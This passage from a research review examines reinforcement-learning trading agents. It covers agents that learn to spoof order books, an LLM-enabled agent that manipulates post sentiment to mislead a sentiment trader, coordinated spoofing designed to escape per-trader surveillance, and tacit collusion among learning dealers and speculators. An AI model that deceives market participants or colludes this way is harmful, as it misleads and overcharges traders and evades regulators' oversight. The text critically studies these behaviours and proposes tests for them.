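### Why tolerance for inventory matters

The paper's estimates for Cisco shares, with five-second steps, show the trade-off. In a sell-heavy book, a sell order has a 6.7% chance of trading and a buy order has an 18.5% chance. In a buy-heavy book, a sell order's chance rises to 17.7%. Suppose the market maker holds one unit and the book is sell-heavy and stays that way unless a large bid makes it buy-heavy. The table compares three plans over two steps.

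| Plan | Expected number of trades | Chance of ending with no units | Chance of ending with two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell in both steps | 0.13 | 13% | 0% |
| Small bid, then offer to sell | 0.25 | 5% | 17% |
| Large bid, then offer to sell | 0.36 | 14% | 15% |

The large bid gives almost the same chance of getting rid of the unit as offering to sell twice and earns nearly three times as many half-spreads, but it has a 15% chance of leaving the market maker with two units. Over these two steps, without discounting, the large bid beats two offers to sell when $\alpha$ is below about 0.11 times the spread. A more cautious market maker, with a higher $\alpha$, would offer to sell instead.

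Part of this gain does not come from misleading anyone. Even when no one is misled, a small bid beats two offers to sell if $\alpha$ is below about 0.05 times the spread, because buying is easy in a sell-heavy book and every trade earns half the spread. False volume changes the choice between bidding and selling only when $\alpha$ is between about 0.05 and 0.11 times the spread. Below that range, bidding is already the better choice, and false volume makes it more profitable.

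Cartea and colleagues prove more generally that spoofing disappears from the best policy when aversion to inventory is high enough, and also as the spread approaches zero, because market orders then cost almost nothing. But their bound on aversion is very loose. With the Cisco estimates, it is at least 4.9 times the spread, whereas they say that a realistic aversion $\alpha$ is several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, so the bound cannot rule out spoofing by a realistic market maker.

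The calculations also show that a market maker that spoofs sometimes wants its large bid to trade, a motive that the usual picture of spoofing leaves out. For Amazon shares, in the case plotted, it always prefers the bid to trade, because it expects to resell the unit quickly in the book it has just unbalanced. For Cisco, it prefers this when its aversion is low, but at higher aversion it hopes the bid will not trade.

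The U.S. definition of spoofing requires an intent to cancel, so it excludes orders that the trader hopes will trade. Cartea and colleagues see this as a limit of the statute, but it could equally mean that their own definition is too broad, since it covers any market maker that posts a large quote on one side and then quotes on the other. When they simulated 50 steps with $\alpha$ = 0.0001 and no initial inventory, a single market maker produced between 25 and 37 spoofing sequences, depending on the stock and step length. Behavior this frequent is closer to routine quoting than to occasional deception.

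### The test on Nasdaq data

Cartea and colleagues checked their conditions on six heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in April 2023, using time steps of 5, 1 and 0.5 seconds. They placed hypothetical one-unit orders at the back of the queue and used the recorded data to work out whether each would have traded within the step. The table shows the results for three stocks with five-second steps.

| Stock | Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral | Buy-heavy book |
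|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Sell | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.177 |
| Cisco | Buy | 0.185 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| Apple | Sell | 0.439 | 0.478 | 0.582 |
| Apple | Buy | 0.621 | 0.521 | 0.469 |
| Tesla | Sell | 0.605 | 0.628 | 0.673 |
| Tesla | Buy | 0.668 | 0.620 | 0.605 |

The two inequalities hold for all 18 combinations of stock and step length. The chances are also in the required order in every case except Tesla at one second, where the order fails by 0.0001, too little to matter. Cartea and colleagues conclude that market conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to algorithms learning to spoof.

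The data do not fully support that conclusion. The estimates show how often orders trade when the book is lopsided, but a book is often lopsided because traders have reacted to news, and the same news can bring in the market orders that fill the other side. Nobody in this study placed a large order and cancelled it to see whether the fill rates changed. If buyers were responding to the news and ignoring the queue, the table would look the same, but spoofing would earn nothing.

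Cartea and colleagues relax the assumption that a large order always tips the balance of the order book. For most of the stocks, their conditions still hold if the order fails to do this in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, they hold only if the failure rate is below a limit that ranges from 4% to 20%, depending on the step length.

Cisco is also the stock where making the book buy-heavy helps a seller most, raising the chance from 0.067 to 0.177. But with average queues, a trader would need to add about 2,000 shares at the best bid to do this in Cisco, compared with about 210 in Tesla, where the benefit is small. The test does not account for this difference in the number of shares needed.

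The theorem also doesn't establish whether training succeeds, because it assumes the algorithm finds the best policy. Cartea and colleagues calculate that policy directly for one market maker. They run Q-learning only in an extension with two market makers, whose algorithms can learn to coordinate their spoofing.

### A learner free to spread its orders

*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) gives a market maker far more freedom. Every 30 seconds for ten minutes, the agent divides up to 2 or up to 20 lots (a lot is the smallest tradable quantity) among market orders and limit orders at the three best prices on each side, and it can hold some back. Its reward is cash flow plus the change in the value of its inventory, minus a small penalty for holding inventory. At the end, a market order closes any remaining position.

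The learner was tested in three markets. The first has only traders who act at random, the second adds traders who follow the current order imbalance, and the third also includes traders who follow a smoothed average of past imbalance. The table compares the learner's mean profit, in ticks per available lot, with that of a simple rule that always quotes half its lots at the best bid and half at the best ask.

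| Background traders | Learner, 2 lots | Simple rule, 2 lots | Learner, 20 lots | Simple rule, 20 lots | Learner's volume cancelled (2 lots / 20 lots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.03 | 4.40 | 4.66 | 3.84 | 25% / 40% |
| Random and current imbalance | 9.11 | 5.47 | 5.68 | 2.88 | 36% / 47% |
| Random, current and smoothed imbalance | 8.55 | 3.95 | 4.99 | 0.73 | 41% / 56% |

The learner earns more and cancels more of its orders when imbalance followers are present. A spoofer would be expected to do both, but so would an honest market maker that has learned to read the imbalance and withdraw quotes before the price moves against it. Cheridito and Weiss give the second explanation.

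The learner has an incentive to move the imbalance. In the version with random traders and followers of the current imbalance, random traders send about 0.087 market buy orders per second. The followers send buy orders at a rate per second of four times the imbalance, so an imbalance of 0.022 doubles the flow. Suppose the volume on each side, weighted as these traders weight it, is 25 lots. If the learner adds 20 lots at the best bid, the imbalance rises to 0.29 and the followers send more than one buy order per second. The learner observes both the queues and its own orders, so it can also tell what it has caused.

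The published evidence suggests that the agent does not follow the classic spoofing pattern. When it holds a large inventory, it places more of its volume on the selling side, as an honest market maker would, whereas a spoofer that owned shares would place large buy orders to attract buyers. This tendency is strong with 2 lots and weaker with 20. However, Cheridito and Weiss report average allocations, and a policy that alternated between heavy bids and heavy offers could produce the same averages as one that quoted evenly.

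The profits are ambiguous too. Adding traders who follow the current imbalance raises the learner's profit per lot by 51% when it has 2 lots and by 22% when it has 20. This slightly favours forecasting over manipulation as the explanation, because a learner with more lots can move the book more and so should gain more from manipulation. But larger positions are also harder to unwind, which could account for the smaller increase.

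Cheridito and Weiss do not discuss manipulation or report testing whether the learner's own orders drive the imbalance. This would be easy to test in their simulator by having the other traders calculate the imbalance without the learner's orders.

### A learner that can also write posts

Agents can also mislead other traders through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, trained an agent that both trades and controls a language model. About every 30 seconds, the agent chooses how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a sentiment to express about the stock, on a scale from −1 to 1. The language model turns that number and a list of recent orders into a social media post.

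The intended audience is a scripted sentiment trader. About once a minute, it reads a sample of posts, uses another language model to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. The rest of the market is a replay of recorded Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. These recorded orders cannot change in response to the posts, so the posts can mislead only the sentiment trader.

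Byrd reports that the agent learned to increase its total reward and profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. The researcher built much of this behavior into the setup, because the agent directly controls the mood of its posts and the market includes a trader who acts on that mood. The agent only has to learn which mood setting goes with which trade. Its reward is the percentage change in its whole portfolio's value, so it benefits from a higher price even before it sells.

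The agent's trading without posts is a weak baseline. Across the nine securities, it earned an average of about $518 a day on the part of the day it had trained on, but only about $20 on a later part of the same day, with losses in five of the nine. A gain from posting is therefore convincing only if it appears in periods outside the training data. The sentiment trader, like Byrd's imbalance traders, also keeps following the signal no matter how much money it loses.

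### What each program needed in order to find its policy

| Study | Available actions | Reward | Method of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Ready-made honest and manipulative trades | Trading costs and a payment at the target | Calculation from known transitions |
| Byrd, posts | Size of trade and mood of post | Percentage change in portfolio value | Neural networks with random noise added to actions |
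| Cartea and colleagues | Small and large limit orders, market orders | Change in wealth minus a penalty for inventory | Calculation of the best policy |
| Byrd, order book | Buy, bid, refresh, cancel, sell, wait | Realised profit minus a cost per request | Q-learning with value-weighted random actions |
| Cheridito and Weiss | Any division of lots among nine uses: a market order or one of three limit-order prices on each side, or held back | Cash and inventory value minus a penalty for inventory | Neural networks that draw allocations at random |

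The two calculated policies show that manipulation can be worthwhile in the model. Because they involve no exploration, they don't show how easily a learner would find it. When programs had to explore, seemingly minor choices mattered a great deal.

In Byrd's order-book experiments, the probability that the learner chooses an action grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. If those values are in dollars, an action that seems ten dollars better than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so a lucky early reward can nearly end exploration. The restricted learner lost 58 dollars a day with unscaled rewards and earned 405 when Byrd scaled them down. With three versions of a simpler method that acts at random in a fixed proportion of steps, it earned between 382 and 482 dollars a day. Byrd trained the unconstrained learner only with scaled rewards and exponential weighting,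 so it is unknown whether the other methods would also have led it to spoof.

Cheridito and Weiss found an even larger effect when they changed the probability distribution from which their learner draws its allocations. In the market with both kinds of imbalance follower and 20 lots, the learner earned 4.99 ticks per lot with their preferred distribution and lost 6.18 with the alternative. Both versions had the same market, reward and available actions. A researcher who tried only the alternative might have concluded that there was nothing to learn in this market.

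## Training several market makers together

A market maker that learns alone keeps whatever its quotes or false orders earn. Two that learn together may undercut each other until neither profits, or settle on prices that leave both better off. Human dealers have faced the same choice. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021) describes Nasdaq in the early 1990s, where the smallest price step was an eighth of a dollar. In 1994, Christie and Schultz found that dealers avoided odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Several dealers suddenly began using odd eighths when newspapers reported the finding. Brokerage firms later paid about $900 million to settle a lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

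Investigators of human collusion usually look for communication. Learning programs may leave none, so the evidence has to come from how they price.

### How the learners are set up

In independent training, each agent adjusts its policy using only its own rewards and treats its rivals as part of the market. Centralised training uses information about every agent, even if each later acts alone. This often makes learning steadier, but it links rivals during training in a way that real competitors would not be linked, so a study of tacit collusion should train its agents independently.

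The agents also need separate rewards, because a shared reward builds in cooperation. Lejmi deliberately used a shared reward, splitting one market maker into an agent that quotes and an agent that manages the inventory. The two learn independently but share a common profit, so they are not competitors.

Using identical algorithms may also favour high prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) summarises an earlier study of bandit algorithms, which learn a value for each action without tracking the state of the market. Prices above the competitive level appeared in some settings, but seemed to occur only when the agents used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. Even then, the high prices emerged very slowly, and the researchers concluded that such collusion was extremely unlikely in financial markets.

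A dealer can retaliate against undercutting only if it detects that it has been undercut. Some simulated dealers observe only their own rewards, some observe their inventory, and some observe every quote from the previous period.

### The competitive benchmark

Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, work out how wide a competitive spread is when two or more dealers face a customer who knows the asset's value $V$ and always trades. The customer buys if the value is above the midprice $m^*$ and sells if it is below. In equilibrium, the best ask $a^*$ and best bid $b^*$ satisfy

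$$a^* = E[V \mid V > m^*], \qquad b^* = E[V \mid V < m^*], \qquad m^* = \frac{a^* + b^*}{2}$$

Suppose the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 9.90 and 10.10 dollars. Customers then buy only when the value is above 10.00, and it averages 10.05 when they do. A dealer who asks less than 10.05 loses money on average, and rivals can undercut one who asks more. The competitive ask is 10.05 and the bid is 9.95, so the spread is 10 cents and dealers make no profit on average. If the range of values doubles, the spread doubles to 20 cents, and dealers still make no profit.

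For this reason, a study should compare profits as well as spreads. One common index is

$$C = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi$ is the dealers' average profit, $\pi^N$ is their profit in a Nash equilibrium of a single round, in which no dealer gains by changing its quote alone, and $\pi^M$ is the highest profit they could earn by acting together. The index is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at full cooperation.

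Onger and Foscari also prove that some learners compete. Their result covers algorithms with no internal regret, meaning that in hindsight a dealer could not have gained by replacing every use of one quote with a different quote. Under a further technical condition, the average quotes of such dealers approach the zero-profit benchmark as the price step shrinks, so learning at the same time is not enough to produce collusion.

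### Two dealers and two quotes

In a small example from Han, each dealer quotes at either a narrow or a wide distance from the midprice. One customer always arrives, and the dealer with the better quote gets the order. If the quotes tie, the dealers split it. The table shows one dealer's profit in two markets that differ only in the narrow distance.

| Market | Own quote | Profit if the rival quotes narrow | Profit if the rival quotes wide |
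|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First | Wide, 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Second | Narrow, 0.41 | 0.205 | 0.41 |
| Second | Wide, 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |

In the first market, a dealer facing a wide quote earns 0.40 by matching it and only 0.10 by undercutting it. It is an equilibrium for both dealers to quote wide, and also for both to quote narrow. Customers pay eight times as much in the wide equilibrium as in the narrow one, although neither dealer needs to threaten the other to keep prices high.

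In the second market, a dealer who undercuts a wide quote earns 0.41 instead of 0.40. Quoting narrow is now better whatever the rival does, so in the only equilibrium both dealers quote narrow and earn 0.205 each. If both keep quoting wide, the benchmark index is 1, and something must be stopping them from undercutting.

### Why the price step matters

A dealer must give up more to undercut in the first market than in the second. Two dealers who quote at distance $s$ earn $s/2$ each. If one improves its quote by a price step $\Delta$, it gets the whole order and earns $s - \Delta$, which is more than $s/2$ only if $s > 2\Delta$. In the first market the step is 0.70, so undercutting a quote of 0.80 would reduce the dealer's earnings. In the second the step is 0.39, so undercutting the same quote would raise them slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41.

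A tick of one cent can therefore protect a margin of up to two cents between two dealers, and a tick of ten cents can protect up to twenty. With $N$ dealers and a tick size of $\Delta$, the protected margin falls to $\Delta N/(N-1)$. This approaches a single tick as $N$ grows, so adding dealers reduces the protected margin but cannot remove it.

Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, reach a similar conclusion for learning algorithms. They prove that many such algorithms converge to equilibria of the single-round game in a symmetric two-player repeated game. In their market-making application, the algorithms tacitly collude to earn excess profits, and a large tick size hinders competition. A smaller tick size lowers customers' trading costs but slows convergence.

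If the algorithms settle on single-round equilibria, their profits don't depend on punishing anyone. A regulator could then reduce those profits by changing the tick size, without proving any understanding between the dealers. Convergence is slower with a small tick, so researchers have to train the algorithms for longer before they can tell a lasting high price from a temporary one.

### Cooperation or too little exploration

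Han trained independent Q-learners in the second market, where undercutting is profitable. The learners chose each quote with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the quote's estimated value and the temperature $\lambda$ controls exploration. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and starting estimates of 0 for the narrow quote and 0.02 for the wide one, the learners settled on the wide quote in eight of ten runs, which looks like cooperation against each dealer's immediate interest.

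This result comes from the first period. With those starting estimates, each dealer quotes wide with probability 88%, so both quote wide with probability 78%. When they do, each dealer's estimate for the wide quote jumps to the 0.40 it has just earned, because the learning rate starts at about 1. The estimate for the narrow quote is still 0, so the chance of trying it falls to $e^{-40}$, or about four in a billion billion, and neither dealer learns that undercutting would earn 0.41.

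The same reasoning fits the other version of the experiment, in which both estimates start at 0. Both dealers then open with the wide quote in a quarter of cases, and two of Han's ten runs did not reach the narrow quote. Han ended training once the preferred quotes had stayed unchanged for a million periods, but learners that have stopped exploring easily meet that criterion.

Too much exploration can also keep quotes wide. In another of Han's experiments, two dealers chose among ten quotes from 0.1 to 1.0. The only equilibrium was 0.1, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the most common quote was 0.3. Calculated from the published probabilities, the lower of the two dealers' quotes averages about 0.32, compared with 0.39 if both dealers chose entirely at random. The learners had therefore moved toward competition but were still quoting too randomly to reach it. In a related example with four quotes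 on each side, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 made the lowest pair of quotes 99.6% likely in theory.

*Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) cites similar evidence from electricity markets, where Abada and Lambin concluded that apparent collusion may result from imperfect exploration. One can test for this by restarting training from the learned policies and forcing each dealer to try narrower quotes for long enough to estimate their value. If prices then fall and stay low, the earlier prices were high because learning was unfinished.

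### Can the dealers punish undercutting?

In economics, collusion usually includes a punishment for undercutting. Most of Han's dealers have no memory, so they cannot follow a strategy such as "quote narrow if the rival did so last time". Han therefore calls their behaviour cooperation instead of collusion. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) makes the related point that any punishment is obscure when dealers can't observe their competitors' actions, especially if they have several competitors.

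Han also trained dealers who could see both dealers' previous quotes. With four possible quotes on each side and a discount factor of 0.9, these dealers earned an average of 0.112 per period, compared with 0.093 for dealers with the same discount factor but no memory and 0.100 for dealers who valued only the current period.

Retaliation could explain the higher profit, but a simpler explanation is that quoting the second-lowest distance on both sides is itself an equilibrium of a single round in this market, so the dealers could earn more without punishing anyone. Learning may also have been incomplete. In a market without states, today's quote cannot affect tomorrow's opportunities, so caring about the future should not change behaviour. Yet far-sighted dealers without memory filled only 1.35 orders per period instead of almost 2, and earned less, which suggests that they had not finished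 learning.

A more direct test, which Han does not report, would force one trained dealer to undercut for a single period, then let both follow their policies. If the other dealer responds with narrow quotes and both later return to wide ones, that is evidence of punishment, but if it ignores the cut, it isn't enforcing wide quotes. Even dealers who cannot see one another's quotes may be able to react to market prices, which matters more for the speculators in the next section.

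### Spreads above the equilibrium level

Cont and Xiong compare learned spreads with a competitive and a collusive benchmark. In their model, several dealers quote prices for one asset whose midprice moves at random. Customers ask all the dealers for quotes. A dealer's chance of getting the trade falls as its own quote widens, and it rises or stays the same as its rivals' quotes widen. Each dealer maximises discounted profit minus a cost for holding inventory.

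The competitive benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, computed by fictitious play, in which dealers repeatedly respond to one another's strategies. The collusive benchmark is a Pareto optimum, a set of quotes from which no dealer can gain without another losing. Neural networks are then trained with a decentralised version of a multi-agent actor-critic method, without the dealers sharing information. The learned spreads were significantly above the Nash level.

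This is better evidence than a wide spread alone, because the benchmark already includes inventory costs and the market power that comes from imperfect competition. But the cause is uncertain. In the model, each dealer's strategy depends only on its own inventory, so a dealer cannot directly retaliate against a rival's last quote. The dealers may have reached a cooperative outcome by adjusting to each other during training, or training may have ended before they learned how much they would gain by undercutting.

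The rule for filling quotes may contribute to the high spreads. When a small price cut wins only a few more orders, each dealer gets a weak signal that undercutting is profitable. Xiong and Cont's earlier paper, *Interactions of market making algorithms*, also tied its findings to a specific mechanism of competition between dealers.

### When the agents have different objectives

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report that dealers competed without colluding. They trained a profit-seeking dealer, Agent A, in a market where a separate program made the volatility and order flow difficult. They then fixed A's policy and trained other dealers against it. B1 maximises its own profit, B2 minimises its opponent's profit, and B\* learns how to combine the two aims. The table shows averages in a market with fixed conditions. The spread is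 the average of the two dealers' own spreads, not the gap between the best bid and best ask.

| Dealers present | Average spread | Profit | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4.96 | 506 | Nearly all |
| B1 alone | 4.19 | 437 | Nearly all |
| A and B1 | 4.62 | 193 and 275 | 37% and 63% |
| Two copies of B1 | 4.24 | 219 and 223 | 50% each |
| A and B2 | 4.01 | 81 and 261 | 16% and 84% |
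| B1 and B2 | 3.65 | 105 and 234 | 24% and 76% |
| A and B\* | 4.63 | 172 and 285 | 33% and 67% |
| B1 and B\* | 4.28 | 215 and 219 | 47% and 53% |

A market maker's objective affects how it quotes. B2 quotes much closer to the midprice than the others, takes most of the orders and lowers the average spread. The hybrid B\* puts about 70% of the weight on its own profit and quotes almost as widely as B1.

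The evidence that the profit-seeking dealers compete is much weaker. Two copies of B1 quote slightly wider than one alone, and together they earn 442, about the same as the 437 that one earns alone. The second dealer halves the first one's business without saving customers anything. B2, which receives no reward for its own profit, earns 234 against B1, slightly more than a second B1 does. The difference is small compared with the variation between episodes, but it suggests that a B1 dealer could gain by undercutting its copy.

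Wang, Ventre and Polukarov do not compute an equilibrium, but their rule for filling orders allows an estimate. A dealer at distance $d$ from the midprice receives a share of the orders proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$. If inventory costs are ignored, $N$ identical dealers are in equilibrium when

$$d = \frac{N}{(N-1)\alpha}$$

The reported quotes and market shares imply that $\alpha$ is about 1.4 to 1.6. The equilibrium spread for two dealers would then be roughly 2.5 to 2.9, well below the 4.24 that two copies of B1 quote.

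The two copies of B1 probably quote wide because B1 trained against A, which quotes wide and has a fixed policy that could not respond to B1. By the same estimate, the best reply to A is a quote about 2.0 from the midprice, close to the 2.1 that B1 learned. Collusion is unlikely to be the reason, because the two copies never trained against each other and so had no opportunity to learn either to collude or to compete.

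The researchers suggest that they found no collusion because the midprice moves independently of the dealers. This independence prevents the dealers from manipulating the midprice, but they could still charge a large margin around it. The formula also shows that the equilibrium distance is $1/\alpha$ even with infinitely many dealers, because the filling rule still gives some orders to a dealer with a poor quote.

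### Does adding dealers help?

Han argues that adding dealers is not an effective way to prevent cooperation, because even infinitely many learning dealers may not all choose the lowest quote. Each dealer's share of the profit shrinks as the number of dealers, $N$, grows. If the temperature falls more slowly than $1/N$, all quotes eventually look equally good and the dealers choose among them at random. If it falls faster, they all choose the lowest.

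Customers trade at the best quote rather than the average one. If 20 dealers choose at random among ten possible quotes, at least one of them offers the lowest quote in 88% of periods, and that share approaches 100% as the number of dealers grows. With many dealers, customers therefore nearly always get the competitive price, even though most dealers quote a worse one. A study of many learners should report the price customers paid as well as the average quote.

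In experiments on other markets, algorithms have taken millions of pricing periods to reach high prices. Han notes that trading algorithms, unlike online shops, can get through that many periods very quickly. But at one quote a second, a million periods takes about 43 trading days of six and a half hours. The market would have to stay similar for that long, and the dealers would have to keep the same algorithms.

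### When maker and taker both gain from a higher price

A market maker can also profit from a rise in the midprice. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) studies one market maker and one trader who takes its prices. They represent the two sides of a whole market, not rival dealers agreeing on a spread. The maker chooses how strongly purchases and sales move the price, and the trader chooses how much to trade. Price impact grows with the square root of the quantity traded, but can be stronger for purchases than for sales.

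Suppose purchases and sales are equally likely, a purchase raises the price by 1%, and a sale lowers it by 0.2%. The price then rises by an expected 0.4% per round. If the price is 10 dollars and each of two agents holds 100 shares, each gains an expected 4 dollars on paper that round. Both can gain without taking money from each other because they value their shares at the new price.

Foscari and colleagues measure overpricing relative to the path the price would have followed under the same random shocks without price impact. They prove that agents who adjust their strategies by a standard gradient method reach the region of persistent overpricing in finite time, and that the incentive to overprice remains when the agents value long-term wealth. The expected profit from execution is zero, so a regulator looking only at dealers' trading margins would miss the distortion.

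The overpricing depends heavily on what the model leaves out. The two agents hold all the shares, so they cannot both sell at the inflated price, and the asset never makes a payment based on its real value. The model also excludes short positions, on the grounds that they cancel out across the market, so no outside trader can bet against the rise. Rewarding the agents for cash after liquidation, or adding traders who sell when the price exceeds their estimate of value, would test whether the overpricing persists. The study shows a shared incentive to inflate a valuation, which is different from dealers overcharging customers.

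### What a real order book would change

| Study | Who learns | How quotes or trades execute |
|---|---|---|
| Han | Several dealers | The best quote takes the order, and ties split it |
| Cont and Xiong | Several dealers | A probability that depends on all the quotes |
| Wang, Ventre and Polukarov | One dealer at a time, against a fixed rival | Dealers share orders according to their distance from the midprice |
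| Cartea, Chang and Penalva | Competing algorithms on a price grid | Payoffs in a repeated game |
| Foscari and colleagues | One maker and one taker | A price-impact formula |

None of these studies has rival market makers competing in an order book that matches individual orders. This matters because most exchanges use time priority. In Han's example, a dealer who matches a wide quote immediately gets half the order. Under time priority, that dealer might get nothing until the first dealer's shares had sold, and so would have more reason to undercut. Equal splitting is closer to the proportional rule used in some futures markets.

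JaxMARL-HFT could run a test of collusion that rewards each agent for its own profit and compares time priority with proportional filling, leaving everything else unchanged.

### Learning to share a false signal

Cartea and colleagues extended their single-agent model of spoofing to two market makers. A single large order still tips the book toward its own side, but if the two makers post large orders on opposite sides, their effects cancel out and the book moves randomly as usual. Each maker sees the state of the book and its own inventory, but not the other's inventory. The model still has no matching engine, and the makers' orders do not compete with each other.

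Market maker 1 is ten times as averse to inventory risk as market maker 2. In the first experiment, each uses the policy that would be best if it were alone. In the second, each starts from that policy, and they then train with Q-learning in the same market until neither policy has changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers repeated this training 1,000 times. The table shows the average number of spoofing sequences over 50 one-second steps, using estimates for Cisco shares.

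| Starting inventories (maker 1, maker 2) | Each alone | Together, trained alone | Together, after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 33.0, 36.5 | 37.1, 37.1 | 20.1, 36.5 |
| 4, 4 | 13.9, 11.6 | 14.7, 12.6 | 0.0, 13.0 |
| 4, −4 | 13.7, 10.4 | 21.3, 18.5 | 0.0, 10.8 |

The first column of results lists the published figures in a different order because they seem not to match their headings. Under the published headings, two cases in which maker 1 starts alone with four units should give the same result, but their counts are 13.7 and 11.6. Listing all of maker 1's results before maker 2's resolves the mismatch for both stocks at all three step lengths.

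The order of the figures affects their interpretation. Cartea and colleagues report that maker 1 disrupts maker 2's spoofing when both start with four units and have trained alone, but in the rearranged figures maker 2 spoofs slightly more than it would by itself. The clearest effect appears after further learning, when maker 1 stops starting sequences in two of the three cases and maker 2 continues much as before. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which maker 1 takes advantage of maker 2's false signals. In those two cases, the share of large orders that cancel out also falls from 1.8% and 4.6% to zero.

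However, further learning barely changes either maker's count for Amazon shares with five-second steps. The experiments also don't include a comparison with a single market maker that continues learning online, so some of maker 1's change could come from the second training method rather than the presence of maker 2. The published counts don't measure either maker's earnings, so they can't establish that the new arrangement is more profitable for both.

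If the makers coordinate, they mislead their customers, whereas dealers who quote wide spreads only overcharge theirs. Competition might narrow the makers' spreads and still leave them with a shared interest in a misleading order queue.

Coordination also makes the conduct harder to detect. Maker 1 can benefit from a large bid by maker 2 without placing a false order itself, so a surveillance program that examines each trader separately would find nothing unusual about maker 1. A simulation could reveal the link by stopping the book from responding to maker 2's large orders. If maker 1 then earns less, it was profiting from maker 2's signal.

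## Training several speculators together

Dealers who keep their spreads wide overcharge customers but can leave the midprice accurate. When speculators with private information trade, they push the price towards the asset's true value, and their profit shrinks as it gets there. They earn more together if they all trade less, but this leaves the price less accurate. Traders who must complete large orders have a similar problem, because each one's purchases make the others' more expensive.

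### Two speculators who know the value

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a new asset appears each period and pays its value when the period ends. The value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The speculators know it exactly and choose how much to buy or sell, while noise traders submit random orders. A market maker, rather than an order book, sets one price for everyone after seeing only the total of all orders, $y$.

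Information-insensitive investors also trade. They buy when the price is below the average value $\bar v$ and sell when it is above, whatever the asset is worth that period. The market maker wants to avoid both inventory and pricing errors, which leads to the price

$$p = \frac{\xi}{\xi^2+\theta}\,y + \frac{\xi^2}{\xi^2+\theta}\,\bar v + \frac{\theta}{\xi^2+\theta}\,E[v\mid y]$$

where $\xi$ measures how strongly the information-insensitive investors respond to the price, and $\theta$ how much the market maker cares about pricing errors. The main experiments use $\xi = 500$ and $\theta = 0.1$. The market maker's estimate of the value, $E[v\mid y]$, then has a weight of 0.0000004, and the price is practically $1 + y/500$. The speculators are in much the same position as two firms that choose how much to sell when extra sales lower the price.

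The table shows what happens, ignoring noise, when the asset is worth 2.

| Behaviour of the two speculators | Units bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 166.7 | 1.667 | 55.6 |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 | 1.500 | 62.5 |
| One trades more, the other keeps to the cartel quantity | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

A cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competitors. A high score on the index from the previous section, which runs from 0 (competition) to 1 (full cooperation), can therefore correspond to a small difference in earnings.

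### How the speculators learn

Each speculator is an independent Q-learner rewarded for its own profit. It observes the current value and the previous period's value and price. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, its Q-table has 46,500 entries. Exploration fades so slowly that each learner tries every order size at random about 1.3 million times.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended each session only when no learner's strategy had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. They interpret each period's asset as a derivative close to expiry, so speculators could hardly train for this long in a live market. The speculators would have to bring policies from a simulation, and the partners they met might have trained elsewhere.

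When the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, far smaller than the speculators' orders, the index averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

### Punishment through the price

A price-trigger strategy can sustain such profits even though the speculators never see one another's orders. Each speculator trades cautiously as long as the last price was close to what cautious trading would have produced. If the price moved too far from that level, each trades aggressively for a while. This lowers everyone's profit, and the prospect of that loss discourages each speculator from trading aggressively while the others are cautious. Edward Green and Robert Porter described this mechanism for human cartels in 1984.

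To test whether the learners do this, Dou and colleagues ran an experiment missing from Han's work with dealers. They forced one trained speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more and its partner earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and afterwards they returned to cautious trading. When the researchers removed the previous price from what the learners observe and trained them again, the index fell to zero. These results are strong evidence that the speculators sustain their profits by reacting to past prices.

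Unexpected noise orders triggered the same response. The learners ignored a shock of 0.25% of their average order, but reacted about equally strongly to shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%. This looks like a learned tolerance for small deviations, but the learners may not have detected the smallest shock. If the price grid is set separately for each value, as the grid of order sizes is, that shock moves the price by only about a ninth of a grid step.

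The learners need no concept of punishment to arrive at this behaviour. According to Dou and colleagues, it develops in three stages:

1. While partners trade at random, aggressive orders look best, so both learners start out aggressive.
2. As exploration fades, both trade aggressively all the time. Prices move far and profits are low, so the learners come to associate large price moves with low future profit.
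3. After a moderate price move, another aggressive order leads back to that low-profit state. Its estimated value falls until a cautious order looks better. Cautious trading by both then keeps price moves moderate.

Aggressive trading is still the best response to a large price move, so the threat of it remains. A higher discount factor raises the index in this market, as expected if the prospect of later losses restrains the learners.

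### High profits from a shared learning bias

Dou and colleagues also raised the standard deviation of noise orders to 100, comparable to a speculator's typical order. A speculator can then infer little from the price about what the other did, and when the researchers forced one speculator to deviate, the other did not respond. Profits still stayed well above the competitive level.

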